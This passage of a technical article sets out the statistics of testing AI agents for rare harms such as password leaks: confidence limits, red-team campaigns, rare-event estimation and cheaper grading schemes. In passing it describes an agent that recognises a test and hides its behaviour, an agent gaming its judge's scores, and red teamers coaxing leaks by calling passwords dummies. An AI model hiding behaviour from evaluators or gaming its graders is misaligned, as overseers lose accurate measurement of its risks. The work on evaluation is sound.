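The last row applies a Bonferroni correction, which gives each of the 50 limits a 0.1% chance of error and replaces 3/n with 6.9/n. Even the 0.15% limit allows 15 leaked passwords a week. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials per checkpoint. Doing that for all 20 behaviours every week would take 30 million trials a year, 15 times the budget.

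If every checkpoint leaks passwords at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the weekly tests will take about five and a half weeks on average to catch it. By then, the model will have published five or six user passwords. Users run five times as many trials as the evaluators, so they will usually find the problem first.

All these figures assume independent trials. Kaur applies the standard correction for related prompts, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the agent's 2,000 trials are equivalent to about 590 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.5%. Kaur calls this a first approximation. Reusing the same prompts every week is worse. If the agent leaks a password only on certain kinds of task, and the 2,000 prompts include none of those tasks, the test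 will not detect the leak for as long as the evaluator keeps the same set.

A report also has to state what it counted. Kaur notes that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and the card didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were judged more harmful. Readers can therefore calculate an interval for the share of prompts (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for the share of responses, even though responses are what users receive.

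### Why clean weeks don't simply add up

After a clean year, the developer might want to quote the 0.003% limit for the agent as a whole. But the trials covered 50 different checkpoints. The chance of a clean year is about

exp( −2,000 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅₀) )

which drops to 5% when the 50 rates average 0.003%. The pooled limit therefore applies to the average. Forty-nine checkpoints that never leak a password, followed by one that leaks in 0.15% of tasks, would have that same average, and the last checkpoint is the one people are using.

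Earlier weeks say something about the current checkpoint only if there is a limit on how far one update can raise the rate. Suppose an update can at most double it. A current rate of p then means at least p/2 last week, p/4 the week before, and so on. These earlier rates add up to less than p, so all the earlier clean weeks together are worth no more than one extra week of trials. Other assumptions give these limits after 50 clean weeks:

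| Largest rise assumed per update | 95% upper limit on the current rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003% |
| A tenth of the current rate | 0.014% |
| 0.001 percentage points | 0.017% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.05% |
| Doubling | 0.075% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.125% |
| No assumption | 0.15% |

Pooling helps a lot only if updates are known to have very little effect on this behaviour, which is hard to establish. Testing whether each update adds less than 0.001 points would take far more trials than the assumption saves, so the evidence would have to come from knowledge of the update itself. But harmless-looking training can have side effects, such as the rise in toxicity that Richter and colleagues found. Assuming that the rate rises by no more than some multiple also fails if an update introduces a behaviour that the agent never showed before, because any multiple of zero is zero.

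### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper limit doesn't say how much safer the agent now looks. For that, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which compares the chance of a clean result at a worrying rate with its chance at an acceptable one:

Λ = [ (1 − worrying rate) / (1 − acceptable rate) ]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is dangerous by Λ gives the odds after the test. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with a worrying rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%. Λ is then 0.77, which is weak evidence. For the agent, with 2,000 trials and rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, Λ is 0.90. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would put the chance of the higher one at 47.5% afterwards.

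Clean results are much stronger evidence when the worrying rate is higher. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean trials reduce the odds tenfold. To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, when the acceptable rate is r times the worrying one, a test of N trials needs a worrying rate of at least about

ln(1/τ) / ( N (1 − r) )

Kaur assumes that nobody could run more than 100,000 trials. If the worrying rate is below about 1 in 72,000 and the acceptable rate is half the worrying rate, seeing no cases in 100,000 trials can't halve the odds that the model has the worrying rate rather than the acceptable one. For harms rarer than this, Kaur argues that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. With the agent's 2,000 weekly trials, the same problem arises when the worrying rate is below about 1 in 1,400.

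The figure of 100,000, however, is an assumption about how many trials are practical. The agent's evaluators run two million trials a year, and using them all on one behaviour of one checkpoint would lower the boundary twentyfold. Kaur has shown that the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. The stakes also affect how strong the evidence must be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, the odds of the worrying rate have to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean trials when the worrying rate is 1%, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

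#### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result on seven of the eight. At a rate of 0.1%, none of the suites is large enough to keep the chance that low. A model with that rate would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

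The suites did worse at comparing models. Their power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% to 59%, so none reached 80%. Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent, and pairing them would increase power. The audit also covers only sample size. One suite measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so a larger version of either would still reveal little about dangerous actions.

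A clean test can be stronger evidence than a single failure when the harm is common enough that it should have appeared several times. With 520 trials and a worrying rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. Even one failure would cut the odds that the model is dangerous about sevenfold, because a 1% rate should produce about five failures. At a rate of 0.01%, one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result. With 2,000 trials, a clean result and one failure carry equal evidence at a rate of about 0.035%. For leaked passwords, therefore, the test can give serious grounds for alarm but very little reassurance. A failure that evaluators can reproduce also proves that the agent is capable of the behaviour, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

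#### Searching for the failure

Evaluators don't have to wait for a failure to turn up. Red teamers look for one, and Kaur's formula covers them too if a trial means a whole campaign. Write q₁ for the chance that a campaign produces the failure in a dangerous model, and q₀ for the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. An unsuccessful campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

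(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same at a worrying rate of 0.1%. If q₀ is 85% instead, five unsuccessful campaigns together cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. If both are 90%, an unsuccessful campaign doesn't change the odds.

The campaign's value therefore depends on how well it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, which its success rate alone doesn't measure. Suppose the red team persuades agents to publish passwords by claiming the passwords are dummies for a demonstration. That might work on nearly any agent, careful or not, and a high success rate would then make the method look better than it is.

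Kaur's percentages are illustrative. To estimate the real q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour. They could train a copy of the agent to leak passwords occasionally and see how often red teamers find the flaw without being told about it. This may overestimate q₁, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, and an agent that recognises the test may hide its behaviour better than the copy did. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Evaluators also have to count a red teamer's 100 messages as one trial if each message is based on the reply to the last.

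### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

A single trial records only whether the agent failed, so a prompt that would cause a failure once in 50 attempts usually looks the same as a harmless one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

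Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger deployment:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
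4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts this straight line for many kinds of distribution. On the line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 makes the agent leak a password with probability 0.0001, and the worst in 1,000 does so with probability 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Extending the line gives a probability of about 0.006 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.05 for the worst in a million.

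Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and the corresponding base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among as many as 500,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 test prompts.

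Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular sentence, which a developer can compute in a single pass through the model. Estimating the probability that the model gives any useful set of instructions required 100 to 500 sampled answers per prompt. A smaller experiment that used sampled answers had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but at much higher probabilities. The smallest test set that Jones and colleagues tried had 100 prompts. Running the agent 100 times on each of 100 prompts would take 10,000 trials, which is five weeks' allowance for one behaviour.

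Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, and they assumed that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The fit also depends on ten prompts, so a different sample can give quite a different forecast. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times and found that rewording alone can make a large difference. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

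### Importance sampling

Another way to measure a rare behaviour is to make it common and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws answers from an altered model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often. Each answer then gets a weight, the probability of that answer under the real model divided by its probability under the proposal:

estimated rate = average of [ weight × (1 if the answer shows the behaviour, 0 if not) ]

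Suppose the agent leaks a password once in 10,000 trials and the proposal does so in half of them. If each leak has a weight of 1/5,000, then 500 trials give about 250 leaks and an estimate of (250 × 1/5,000) / 500 = 1/10,000. The estimate is right on average for any proposal that can produce every failure the agent can. With a poor proposal, however, the weights vary widely, so the estimate from any one test is unreliable.

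*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate how often random inputs would make a chosen token a model's top prediction. It used tiny models of one, two and four layers. The true rates, measured with 4.3 billion runs, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method was limited to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the token, had the lowest error, followed by extrapolating from the model's internal activations. Both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling gave an estimate of zero when its search found no triggering input.

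Even these rankings relied on information that a real evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton used the true rates to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu devised a score that can handle estimates of zero without this adjustment, and a new activation-based method. The best method then depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were weighted. Their method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models when the two were weighted about equally. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could win because it tended to guess too high, which a safety evaluator would usually prefer to guessing too low.

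#### Proposals made from the model itself

Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to full answers from ordinary chat models. They sampled from the model under test after adding a steering vector to its internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless examples, so adding it makes harmful answers more likely. They tuned the steering strength on a tenth of the prompts. Across five models, their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

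The accuracy of the estimates at the rarest rates is uncertain. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per prompt, enough to produce one harmful answer on average if the rate is 1 in 10,000. They also left out prompts on which plain sampling found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far lower (one is 5 in a trillion), and the comparison does not test those.

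Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested even rarer events by choosing ones whose true rates they could calculate. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model trained to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original. They tested more than 300 events, mostly the appearance of a chosen token in a short text, at rates down to 1 in a billion. For single-token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples, 95% of estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

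Those texts were at most 50 tokens long, and Angell and colleagues tested single replies. An agent's session can be thousands of tokens long, and the weight is a product over all of them. If the proposal and the real model consistently differ by 1% per token, the weight is off by a factor of about 400 million after 2,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues limit this by steering only the start of an answer, but nobody in these studies tried it on long sessions with tools.

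### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting methods divide a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the fourth stage is 1 in 10,000. At each stage the evaluator drops the runs that have made the least progress and starts new ones from those that have made the most.

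In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply the idea while the model is writing. At intervals they group the unfinished answers, using the model's internal activations at first and a harm score later. They copy answers in small groups, drop some from large ones, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is right on average however they form the groups. For toxic stories, which occurred at a rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions' estimates were within 5% of the true rate when averaged over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. However, estimates from individual runs varied by more than the rate itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with only five runs per method, at harm rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average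 estimate was 14% to 26% off, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method.

An evaluator without access to the model's weights can use RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. A second, smaller model turns random numbers into strings of tokens that serve as prompts. RareTrap repeatedly keeps the 10% of prompts that produce the most severe behaviour and searches for similar ones. The paper tests it on two behaviours, extremely long answers and endless repetition. Across 12 models, RareTrap needed between 200 and 3,700 queries and estimated rates as low as about 1 in 4,000. In all four checks against plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval. However, changing the model that generates the prompts could change the estimated rate a hundredfold. Eshra and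 colleagues therefore present the rates as a way to compare models and warn against treating them as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

Splitting requires a score for how close a run has come to the event. For events defined by length, the length so far is an obvious score. For an event such as leaking passwords, the evaluator might give points for opening the password file, copying from it and opening a public page. Yang and colleagues argue that many agent failures have no natural score. Their comparison included a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that uses a score to guide step-by-step edits to an answer. The method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

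### After an update

None of these methods can carry its result over to a new checkpoint, although some of the preparation remains usable:

| Method | Can keep | Has to be redone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain trials | Prompts and grading rules | All the trials |
| Forecasting | The sample of prompts | Every elicitation probability and the fitted line |
| Extrapolation from activations | The description of the inputs | The distribution fitted to the activations |
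| Steered proposal | Harmful and harmless example answers | The steering vector, its strength and the samples |
| Proposal with altered weights | The signal used in training | The altered copy and the samples |
| Weighted Ensemble | The harm score | All the samples |
| RareTrap | The prompt generator | All the stages |

A developer who is short of time might want to reuse more than this, for example by basing the forecast on samples from only the ten prompts that were worst last week. If the update makes a different prompt dangerous, the forecast won't include it.

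Reusing an old proposal after an update can give a badly wrong estimate. Importance sampling is right on average over many tests with almost any proposal, but the evaluator runs only one test. Suppose the agent still leaks passwords in the old way once in 10,000 trials, and the old proposal does so in half of its trials. The update adds a new way, such as pasting a password into a public bug report, which happens once in 1,000 trials. The old proposal does this only once in 10,000 trials. With 2,000 samples from that proposal, there is an 82% chance of missing the new failure. The estimate then stays near 1 in 10,000, although the true rate is 11 times as high. If the new failure turns up once, its weight is 10, and the estimate jumps to about 0.5%, nearly five times the true rate. Two thousand plain trials would have had an 86% chance of showing the new failure at least once.

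The usual warning signs don't reveal this problem. Evaluators often judge a proposal by how much the weights vary, and in the 82% of cases without the new failure, the weights look excellent. Yang and colleagues write that the observed weights in their own method "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

Liu and colleagues measured a similar error. They tuned two proposal-based methods, including Angell and colleagues', to find stories above a certain toxicity score. They then lowered the threshold to count milder stories too, which raised the true rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. The two methods' errors grew from 3% and 8% to about 60%, and both estimates were too low. Weighted Ensemble, which draws every sample from the model itself, was off by 1% to 14% after the change. Here the definition of the behaviour changed while the model stayed the same, but the error has the same cause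 as in the password example, because the proposal rarely produces some of the failures that now count.

Refitting the proposal may not solve the problem. A steering vector built from examples of the old leak will push the new checkpoint towards the old leak. Yang and colleagues' training signal has the same limitation. For instance, they suggest rewarding the probability of a delete command when looking for agents that destroy data. If the agent learns to empty folders through a new tool after an update, that signal won't reward it.

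The evaluator can use old failures to check whether the known kinds of leak have become more likely. This involves feeding the saved transcripts to the new checkpoint, computing the probability it gives to each of the agent's steps, and reweighting the samples accordingly. Nothing new has to be generated or graded. To find new kinds of leak, the evaluator still has to sample from the new checkpoint.

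The same test can measure the old leak and look for a new one. The evaluator draws half of the 2,000 trials from the new checkpoint and half from the old proposal, then calculates the weights as if every trial came from an equal mixture of the two. No weight can then exceed 2, so one unexpected result can't distort the estimate much. The old leak still appears about 500 times, and the chance of seeing the new one at least once is 67%, compared with 18% when all 2,000 trials come from the old proposal.

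## Deciding what to sample, what to grade and how often to evaluate

Suppose each of the agent's two million trials a year costs 10 cents to run and 1 cent to grade with another model, and a human grader costs a dollar a minute and needs one minute per trial. Running all the trials then costs $200,000 a year, automatic grading $20,000 and human grading $2 million. Waiting for grades also delays harmless updates or, if the developer has already shipped, leaves users with harmful ones for longer. One person needs about 33 hours to read a week's 2,000 file-deletion transcripts, which is too long for a company like Cursor that ships every five hours.

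At these prices human grading makes up 90% of the bill, so it is the first place to save.

### Grading only what changed

If two checkpoints do the same thing on a prompt, they deserve the same grade, and the prompt contributes nothing to the difference between their failure rates. Write ρ for the share of prompts on which their outputs differ. Then

|change in failure rate| ≤ ρ

The paired comparison used only the 25 prompts on which the grades differed, but evaluators had to grade all the outputs to find them. A computer can check whether the outputs differ before anyone grades them.

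For file deletion, the relevant output is the list of files the agent deleted. Suppose the two checkpoints' lists differ on 10% of prompts, mostly because one checkpoint deletes more temporary files. If failures had risen by half a percentage point, at least 5% of those differing prompts must have changed for the worse. An evaluator can rule that out by grading 59 of the differing prompts and finding none that got worse. Without comparing the lists first, the evaluator would need the same result on 598 randomly chosen prompts.

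Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns this idea into a procedure called DISCERN. It runs the old and new models side by side on users' inputs, in two tiers:

1. **No human grades.** The evaluator tracks how often the models disagree, using a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often anyone looks at it. Once its upper end falls below the tolerance ε, the update passes, because the failure rate can't have changed by more than that.
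2. **Grades on disagreements only.** If the models disagree too often to pass that way, people grade a random selection of the disagreements. An input that had a probability π of selection counts 1/π times, to stand in for the ones nobody graded. The update passes when the upper end of the interval for the change falls below ε. An alarm sounds when the lower end rises above zero.

An update that makes the model slightly worse, but by less than ε, can correctly get either verdict.

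The number of human grades, or labels, follows from a short calculation. Each input adds −1, 0 or +1 to the count of extra failures, and only a share ρ of inputs can add anything but 0, so the variance is at most ρ. Estimating the change to within ε takes on the order of ρ/ε² inputs. People grade only those that differ:

labels ≈ ρ × ρ/ε² = ρ²/ε²

This rate leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Balachandran proves that no valid procedure can improve on it, and that a procedure that doesn't compare outputs first needs about ρ/ε² labels. With 5% disagreement and a tolerance of one percentage point, the first rate gives 25 labels and the second gives 500.

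The constants are large. In Balachandran's experiments at that tolerance, the procedure needed about 20,000 × ρ labels, or about 1,000 at 5% disagreement. The number of labels grew in proportion to ρ rather than ρ² because another term in the error bound, which hardly depends on ρ, determined how many inputs were needed.

The procedure still needed considerably fewer labels when Balachandran replayed it on 715 pairs of classifiers and 70 pairs of language models fine-tuned to classify text. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of 1,672 audits of harmless updates ended with no labels. In the 163 harmless audits where the models disagreed too often for the label-free tier, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for grading every input under the same statistical method. The procedure raised an alarm in 651 of 660 audits where the update had lowered accuracy by at least two points, and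 in none of the 2,406 where accuracy had not fallen. The median alarm came after 964 inputs, which is about 16 hours of use for an agent with 10,000 suitable tasks a week, not counting grading time.

An agent that learns for a week between checkpoints probably won't match the 56%. The harmless classifier updates were small changes, such as storing the weights with fewer bits or retraining with a new random seed, and the median disagreement for each type was 0.05% or less. The fine-tuned language models disagreed on up to 31% of inputs.

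Balachandran also extends the guarantee to a series of updates by dividing one error budget among them, and writes that this rules out bio-creep. That is true only in the sense that no certificate is false. Each certificate still allows a decline of up to ε from the previous model, and those declines can add up. The guarantee also requires fresh inputs for each audit if developers choose later updates based on earlier results.

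DISCERN's main limit is that it requires a score that depends only on the model's answer and the correct answer, as in a multiple-choice test. In most safety tests, a person or a model judges open-ended text, which Balachandran excludes. Two checkpoints almost never write the same transcript, so they would count as disagreeing on nearly every prompt, and graders could skip almost nothing.

Evaluators can avoid this problem when the behaviour is a recorded action. They can tell whether an agent failed by comparing the files it deleted with the files the user wanted to keep, whatever else the agent wrote. They can check the recipient of an email in the same way. Manipulation and bad medical advice have no equivalent record to check. Running two versions side by side is also harder with agents than with classifiers, because agents take actions, so the second version would need its own copy of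 the user's files.

### Correcting a model judge

Where a behaviour needs judgement, a language model can grade every transcript cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Evaluators can measure those mistakes by having people grade a random sample as well:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all trials + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge flags 60 of the 2,000 file-deletion transcripts, or 3.0%. People grade 200 at random and find that the judge was wrong about two of them, both times by flagging a harmless deletion. The correction is −2/200, or −1.0 percentage point, which lowers the estimate to 2.0%. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the 200 human grades alone. People would have to grade about 400 transcripts to do as well without the judge.

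*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a result by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that correcting for a judge's mistakes saves at most half the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Roughly speaking, such a judge makes mistakes about as often as the model does, so measuring its mistakes takes nearly as much work as measuring the model's. A developer testing its newest model often has no better model to use as the judge, but it can still give the judge information that the tested model lacked, such as the list of files the user wanted to keep.

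For rare behaviours, even a very good judge produces mostly false flags. If it wrongly flags one transcript in 1,000, and the agent leaks a password once in 10,000 trials, then 25,000 trials produce about 25 false flags and two or three real leaks. People can read all the flagged transcripts in half an hour. The leaks that the judge misses are a bigger problem, because a random sample of the unflagged transcripts will almost never contain one. To estimate how many it misses, evaluators can add transcripts of known leaks to the judge's queue. If it flags all of 100 such transcripts, it probably misses fewer than 3% of leaks like those, though new kinds of leak may be harder to recognise.

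Evaluators have to repeat the correction for each checkpoint, because the judge's accuracy can change as the agent changes. OpenAI advises evaluators to review samples at every assessment for exploited loopholes, refusals and broken tasks. The risk of misgrading is greatest when the developer also trains the agent on the judge's scores. The agent can then learn to do what the judge scores highly, and the scores will overstate its improvement.

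### Choosing which prompts people grade

People don't have to grade a uniform random sample. They can grade mostly prompts on which the judge has low confidence, but Zhou and colleagues show that this can backfire when the evaluator wants to stop as soon as the evidence is conclusive.

Their method, SOLD, decides whether an update improved accuracy by more than a tolerance δ, worsened it by more than δ, or did neither. It runs four betting tests on the same human grades, and each test rejects its null hypothesis when the evidence reaches 2/α, which is 40 for a 5% error rate. Whatever the true change is, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true null hypotheses. Each has at most a 2.5% chance of being rejected, so the chance of a wrong decision stays within 5% whenever the evaluator stops.

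For every prompt, the judge first predicts the result, which is +1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator then draws one prompt at a time for a person to grade. Each grade gives an estimate of the change in accuracy:

estimate = μ + (Y − m) / r

Here μ is the judge's average prediction over all prompts, Y is the result according to the person, m is the judge's prediction for that prompt, and r is how often the evaluator draws the prompt relative to uniform sampling.

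The traditional choice of r, Neyman allocation, minimises the variance of the estimate, so it rarely draws prompts on which the judge is confident. Suppose the judge is almost certain that only the new version answered correctly, so m is close to 1. If the person finds the opposite, Y − m is about −2. That moves the estimate by −2 under uniform sampling, but by −20 if r is 0.1. The gambler must be able to survive that loss, so every bet must be about a tenth as large, and the evidence builds up slowly even if the judge never makes such a mistake.

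Zhou and colleagues compare a prompt where the judge gives 99% to the new version with one where it gives each version 40%. Neyman allocation draws the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second, and the first then restricts the bets about 11 times as much. SOLD avoids this by drawing each prompt at least in proportion to how far its result could fall below the judge's prediction. Above that minimum, it favors the prompts whose labels make the evidence grow fastest.

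The table gives the average number of labels each method needed as a multiple of SOLD's. The simulations used pools of 3,000 prompts. For MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the labels came from the answer key instead of human graders.

| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform sample, corrected judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Sampling for the most power in a fixed-size test | 1.35 | 3.14 |
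| Half Neyman allocation, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform sample, no judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| DISCERN | 2.88 | 6.65 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

DISCERN does badly here because its estimate uses only the human grades, while most of the other methods also use the judge's predictions. Neyman allocation needed more labels as the judge became more accurate. In the hardest simulated case, it needed 1,426 labels when the judge was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 when it was 99.9% accurate.

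A uniform sample with a corrected judge came fairly close to SOLD and is much easier to run, so it would be a reasonable default for most evaluators. The large savings over human grading alone on MMLU-Pro also depended on an unusually good judge. Claude Opus 5.5 judged much weaker models, such as Llama-2, and when only one version was right, it picked that version about 98% of the time. In a separate test on question-answering systems, which used real human grades and gave the judge reference answers, uniform sampling without a judge needed 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD.

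SOLD can handle open-ended output, but it too needs more labels for it. When the two versions gave the same answer to 85% of the simulated prompts, SOLD needed between 23 and 159 labels per decision. When every answer differed, as happens with free text, it needed between 128 and 1,535. In the simulations where the judge was most overconfident, SOLD needed nearly twice as many labels unless it kept adjusting the judge's probabilities to match the human grades. The overconfidence didn't lead to more wrong decisions, because SOLD's guarantee doesn't depend on the judge.

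These tests used tolerances of 2 to 10 points, far wider than the half-point tolerance for file deletion. The 5% error rate also applies only to the prompts in the pool and doesn't include the sampling error from choosing those prompts.

### Reading the suspicious transcripts

Most teams direct their graders to transcripts that look bad, such as those that a filter flagged or a user complained about. This is a good way to find failures, but it can't measure how common they are unless the evaluator knows each transcript's chance of being selected.

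Suppose a filter marks 60 of the 2,000 file-deletion transcripts as suspicious. Graders read all 60, along with a random tenth of the other 1,940. They find 30 failures among the 60 and one among the 194. The failure in the random tenth stands for ten, so the estimated rate is

(30 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 2,000 = 2.0%

The graders found failures in 31 of the 254 transcripts they read, or 12%, but that rate reflects which transcripts they read more than how often the agent fails. Counting only the failures among suspicious transcripts gives 1.5% and leaves out any the filter didn't flag. The weighted estimate requires reading about an eighth as many transcripts as a full count, although the single failure with a weight of ten adds nearly half a percentage point to its standard error.

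Unweighted figures are especially misleading for comparing checkpoints. If graders read more transcripts after a bad week, they will find more failures even if the agent hasn't changed.

Almost any selection rule is acceptable if it gives every relevant transcript some chance of selection and fixes that chance before anyone knows the grade. Balachandran tested a judge designed to point graders to the wrong cases, and the intervals still contained the true change in all 48 runs. But if a team grades a case because a user has already complained about the result, the intervals are no longer guaranteed to be valid. Complaints belong in a separate queue, where they can prompt an investigation without counting toward the estimated rate.

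### Weekly tests or quarterly audits

A fixed number of trials can go into many small tests or a few large ones. Suppose the agent starts leaking passwords once in 10,000 trials and doesn't stop. Over 50 weeks, the developer could run 100,000 trials as weekly tests of 2,000 or as four tests of 25,000.

If the tests are T weeks apart, each has a probability q of showing the behaviour, and the behaviour starts at a random moment between two tests, then

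mean delay = T × (1/q − 1/2)

The weekly test has a q of 18%, which gives a mean delay of 5.0 weeks. The earlier figure of five and a half weeks was higher because it counted the whole week in which the behaviour began. The quarterly audit has a q of 92% and a mean delay of 7.4 weeks, most of which is spent waiting for the next audit.

| Tests in 50 weeks | Trials per test | 95% upper limit after a clean test | Mean delay at 1 in 10,000 | Mean delay at 1 in 100 | Chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 leak that lasts one week |
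|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 5.0 weeks | 0.5 weeks | 18% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.4 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 13% |
| 4 | 25,000 | 0.012% | 7.4 weeks | 6.3 weeks | 7% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.003% | 25 weeks | 25 weeks | 2% |

Testing more often hardly speeds up the detection of a behaviour this rare. The agent leaks a password once in 10,000 trials on average, and the developer runs 2,000 trials a week, so the mean delay can't drop below 5 weeks however finely the developer divides the trials. Moving from weekly to quarterly tests adds about two and a half weeks of delay, or two to three more leaked passwords at 10,000 tasks a week. But a clean quarterly audit gives an upper limit on the leak rate 12 times as tight as a clean weekly one, although only for the checkpoint audited. Ten tests a year look like a good compromise, with a limit five times as tight as the weekly one and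 only about three more days of delay.

The testing schedule matters a great deal for a common behaviour. If the agent starts emailing the wrong person in 1% of tasks, a weekly test will almost certainly catch it the first time, but a quarterly audit will leave it running for about six weeks.

Weekly tests are also better at catching behaviours that come and go. Suppose one checkpoint leaks passwords and its successor, a week later, doesn't. The weekly test has an 18% chance of catching the leak. A quarterly audit has an 8% chance of falling in the right week and, if it does, a 92% chance of catching the leak, so its overall chance is 7%. If the bad checkpoint leaked in 1% of tasks instead, the weekly test would be nearly certain to catch it, but the quarterly audit would still have a 92% chance of missing it by falling in another week.

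### A layered plan

Since common and rare behaviours need different schedules, the developer can combine a cheap screen of every checkpoint, a retest when the screen raises an alarm, and an occasional deep audit. For the agent, suppose 16 of the 20 behaviours are fairly common, like file deletion, and four are rare and serious, like leaking passwords. The same two million trials could then go as follows:

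| Layer | Trials a year | Transcripts people read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly screen: 1,000 trials on each of 20 behaviours | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 833 |
| Retests: up to 40 false alarms, 6,000 fresh prompts on each of two checkpoints | 480,000 | 24,000 | 400 |
| Deep audits: 25,000 trials on each of four rare behaviours, four times | 400,000 | 8,000 | 133 |
| Replacing the screening prompts twice, with one overlapping update each time | 120,000 | 2,000 | 33 |
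| **Total** | **2,000,000** | **84,000** | **1,400** |

At the prices assumed earlier, this costs about $300,000 instead of $2.2 million. Human grading falls from more than 33,000 hours to less than one person's working year. Running the agent now accounts for two-thirds of the cost, so grading fewer transcripts wouldn't save much more.

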